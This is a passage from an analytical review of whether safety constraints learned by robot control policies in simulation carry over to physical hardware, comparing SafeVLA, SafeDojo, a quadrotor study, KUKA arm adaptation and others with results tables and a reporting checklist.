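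Another simulated test resembles the visual part of the sim-to-real gap. The researchers changed the colours, lighting or materials in the search task, first separately and then together. SafeVLA's safety cost rose from 1.9 to between 2.5 and 3.2, while its success rate fell only from 86.5 per cent to between 80 and 84. The policy's weights and the physics stayed the same, so the extra violations came from the altered images. On hardware, the same pattern could easily look like lost caution.

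### What SafeVLA's physical trials measured

The physical trials tested one pick-up task on a robot with two arms and two hands, whereas the simulated benchmark uses a Stretch RE1, a wheeled robot with one arm. Zhang and colleagues report that the physical robot avoided obstacles as it had in simulation, and provide videos. They give no success rate, safety cost, number of trials or comparison with a reward-only policy.

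They also changed perception and control together, using pose-estimation software to turn camera images into object positions and a separate controller to carry out the policy's commands. In addition, they tuned the simulator's physics to match the real arms. These changes are sensible ways to make a transfer work, but combining them makes it impossible to tell which one preserved the robot's safety.

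Zhang and colleagues conclude that safety constraints learned in simulation transfer effectively to the physical world. Their trials rule out only a complete failure to avoid obstacles in this one task. Violations may have risen, fallen or stayed the same, and if they rose, the cause could be reduced caution, poorer perception or poorer control.

### A reward-only comparison on a physical arm

*SafeDojo* (2026) comes closest to the full comparison of cost-trained and reward-only policies in simulation and on hardware. It trains a VLA model inside a world model, a network that predicts video of what would happen after each action. A second network estimates the probability that the arm will touch an obstacle, and training keeps a score based on the riskiest moments from exceeding a set limit.

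An appendix reports trials on physical Franka arms. The five tasks included putting a bowl on a plate and bread in a toaster, always with a box in the arm's usual path. A safe success meant completing the task without touching the box. All the policies started from the same model. The simulated results here also come from layouts with an obstacle in the arm's path.

| Policy | Trained on | Simulation: success | Simulation: unsafe share of successes | Hardware: success | Hardware: unsafe share of successes |
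|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Reward | 52% | 17% | 36% | 61% (11 of 18) |
| WMPO | Reward | 56% | 17% | 52% | 65% (17 of 26) |
| WoVR | Reward | 50% | 12% | 66% | 67% (22 of 33) |
| SafeVLA's method | Reward and cost | 57% | 12% | 40% | 10% (2 of 20) |
| SafeDojo | Reward and cost | 57% | 13% | 76% | 8% (3 of 38) |

PPO and SafeVLA's method are the best-matched pair. Neither uses a world model, both had the same number of training updates, and their success rates were similar in each setting. A difference in overall skill therefore can't explain why 11 of PPO's 18 successes on hardware touched the box, compared with 2 of 20 for SafeVLA's cost-trained policy. Cost training lowered the unsafe share of successes by 5 percentage points in simulation (1.4-fold) and by 51 on hardware (sixfold). This benefit should have shrunk if the transfer to hardware had destroyed what cost training taught.

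SafeVLA's hardware result is the strongest published evidence here against a general loss of caution on hardware, but it has gaps. Adaptation to the real robot also used 50 collision-free demonstrations per task, so the transfer was not zero-shot. If the demonstrations were used for every policy, they don't explain the difference between PPO and SafeVLA's method. They may still have preserved caution that a zero-shot transfer would have lost. The hardware tasks also differed from the simulated ones.

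The appendix doesn't report collisions in failed trials, although the simulated results include them. Even if SafeDojo hit the box in all 12 of its failed trials, its collision total would be 15, fewer than WMPO and WoVR had in their successful trials alone. For SafeVLA's method, which failed 30 times, the total could be from 2 to 32. With 50 trials per policy, small differences between policies could be due to chance.

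The results also don't show what the cost-trained policies learned. They may have responded to predicted contact or simply learned a route that goes round boxes. The reward-only policies may have detected the box but not acted on it, or not detected it at all. Repeating the trials with a soft foam block in place of the box would help distinguish these explanations, provided the robot could tell the foam from the box.

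### A drone that receives the positions of obstacles

Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation*, largely removed hazard perception from the problem. Their policy flies a quadrotor drone among cylinders and receives the cylinders' positions and sizes directly. Training limits a cost that depends mostly on the worst moments of a flight:

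C = (1/κ) log[(1/T) Σ exp(κc)]

Here c is the cost at each step, T is the number of steps, and κ sets how strongly the highest costs dominate. With κ at 20, a 300-step flight with a cost of 1 at one step and 0 at all others scores 0.71, while an ordinary average would be 0.003. Doubling the flight's length would lower the score only to 0.68, so a drone gains little by spending extra time in empty space.

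The researchers ran the same policy in three settings. One setting combined Gazebo, a more detailed simulator, with PX4, the flight-control software that also runs on the physical drone.

| | Training simulator | Gazebo with PX4 | Physical drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in following the target speed | 0.068 | 0.077 | 0.096 |
| Safety cost | 0.669 | 0.863 | 0.836 |
| Average deepest intrusion into a cylinder | 0.1 mm | 18.8 mm | None |

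Safety cost rose by 29 per cent between the two simulators. The policy had the same weights in both and still received the obstacles' positions, so a failure to detect obstacles can't explain the rise. Tan and colleagues attribute it to noise and to differences in the low-level controller. The physical drone followed its target speed less accurately than the one in Gazebo, but its safety cost was no higher.

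This suggests a control problem, perhaps combined with too small a safety margin. The policy flew close to the cylinders by design, so a small control error could carry the drone over the boundary. On a separate course of twelve legs, the physical drone crossed the boundary once, by up to 8 centimetres. The researchers measured crossings from the drone's centre of mass, so a propeller could cross without being counted. The physical trials covered only 10 of the 100 simulated test cases, too few to detect a small change in the collision rate.

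### Changing the training objective on the physical robot

In *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025) continued training a cost-trained policy on a physical KUKA arm. The arm moved two joints to reach a target. It received more reward the closer it came, and incurred a cost if a joint reached a rotation limit. The policy received the joint angles and the distance to the target as numbers, so it didn't have to recognise anything in a camera image.

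In zero-shot transfer, the arm reached its joint limits on some targets. The researchers then trained the policy further, either on reward alone or on both reward and cost. With reward alone, the arm came closer to its targets but sped up, overshot and hit its limits. With cost included, it approached more slowly, or stayed back from a target near a limit. The same pattern appeared in a simulator they had tuned to resemble the arm.

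The arm was therefore physically able to stay within its limits, and poor vision wasn't the problem. The version trained on cost also gave up progress it could have made, which fits the definition of caution unusually well. But training on the real arm could have taught the policy how far the joints travel before they stop. The original violations may have come from the policy misjudging the arm's movement, even if it gave harm as much weight as before.

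The reward formula may also have made the reward-only version unusually reckless. Each step subtracts the distance to the target from the score, and hitting a limit ends the run. An arm that stayed half a metre away for all 100 steps would score −50, while one that hit a limit after 20 steps at that distance would score −10. A policy trained on reward alone could therefore score higher by hitting a limit.

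In a second task, the arm had to grasp a box without hitting its stand. Training on reward and cost eliminated collisions on the physical arm and raised grasp success from 20 to 60 per cent. Because grasping also improved and this task had no reward-only comparison, the result can't show whether the collisions stopped because the arm became more cautious or more skilled. Both tasks used only five random seeds.

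### Safety constraints outside the policy

In two studies, researchers added a safety constraint outside the policy and left the policy itself unchanged. *Dex-One2Many* (2026) describes a simulation-trained policy that could press a robot hand against the table. This was harmless in the simulator, but on the physical robot it could disengage the coupler that holds the hand. The researchers added a minimum clearance between hand and table to the software that turns the policy's commands into joint movements, and the failure stopped.

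The arm was evidently able to keep the hand clear of the table, and the policy hadn't lost any caution about touching it, because nothing in the simulator had penalized contact. The simulator didn't model one way the robot could break, so a violation on hardware can reflect something the policy never had a reason to learn. *Dex-One2Many* doesn't report how many failures occurred before and after the change.

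*SafeDojo* includes a similar comparison. On hardware, 5 of the common starting model's 10 successes were unsafe, compared with 1 of 9 when AEGIS, a filter, corrected the policy's actions near obstacles. The policy itself stayed the same, which suggests that the arm could have passed the box safely more often. But the filter relies on a geometric model of the scene and may have located the box more accurately than the policy did from camera images, so the fault could lie in the policy's perception or in its response to what it perceived. With 19 successes in total, the difference could also be due to chance.

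### Unsafe successes on a low-cost arm

Fan and colleagues ran a hardware pilot of SafeVLA-Bench on an SO-101, a low-cost robot arm. They trained SmolVLA, a VLA model, on 200 demonstrations recorded on the same arm and had it put four kinds of packaged food and drink in a box. One of the researchers labelled each run from video. The arm completed the task in 26 of 40 runs, and 4 of those 26 were unsafe.

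In all four unsafe successes, the package slipped or fell before the planned release but still ended up in the box. In one, the arm also moved another object. Slipping is most naturally read as a failure of grip, so these runs look like a lack of skill. Four of the five cases in which other objects were disturbed occurred in failed runs.

The pilot provides no evidence about caution lost in transfer, because the policy learned from the physical arm and had no safety training. It does show that unsafe successes occur outside simulators. Its rates aren't comparable with the benchmark's simulated ones, since a person watching a video can't reliably detect a 5-millimetre movement. Forty runs of one policy are also too few to establish how common unsafe successes are.

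More complete measurement on hardware is possible. Fan and colleagues list nine signals that their benchmark needs. A typical arm supplies three directly, including joint torque and contact between parts of the arm, and five more require calibration or estimation. Only the ninth, the movement of bystander objects, needs extra equipment, such as motion capture.

### The checklist applied

Recent papers can also report too little about hardware. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained policies for a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone. In simulation, they compared their method with PPO and tracked the share of episodes with a violation. They report that the physical drone avoided obstacles and stayed inside its arena, but they give no violation rates for hardware, so the results can't rule out any of the explanations.

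| Study | Reward and cost on hardware | Same measures in simulation | Reward-only policy in both | Exposure recorded | Perception or control changed separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (SafeVLA) | No | No | Simulation only | No | No, both together |
| *SafeDojo* | Partly, no collisions in failed runs | Yes, on different tasks | Yes | Partly, one box per trial | Only by adding a filter |
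| Tan and colleagues (drone) | Yes | Yes | No | Partly, shared test cases | Control, between simulators |
| Josifovski and colleagues (reaching) | Yes | Yes | Yes, after further training | No | No, the objective changed |
| *Dex-One2Many* | No | No | No | No | Yes, an added constraint |
| Fan and colleagues (SO-101) | Yes, from video | No | No | Partly, slips per lifted object | No |
| Mestres and colleagues | No | No | Simulation only | No | No |

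Studies often omit hardware tests of a reward-only policy, and SPiDR does too. Researchers have good reason to avoid running a reckless robot, but Tan and colleagues' design suggests a safe way to do it. Their drone receives obstacle positions from software, so a reward-only policy could fly among virtual cylinders. In simulation, a policy trained with a low fixed penalty reached every goal but entered an obstacle in 99 per cent of runs. Flying that policy in an empty room would show how much of the difference between the two policies remains on a physical drone.
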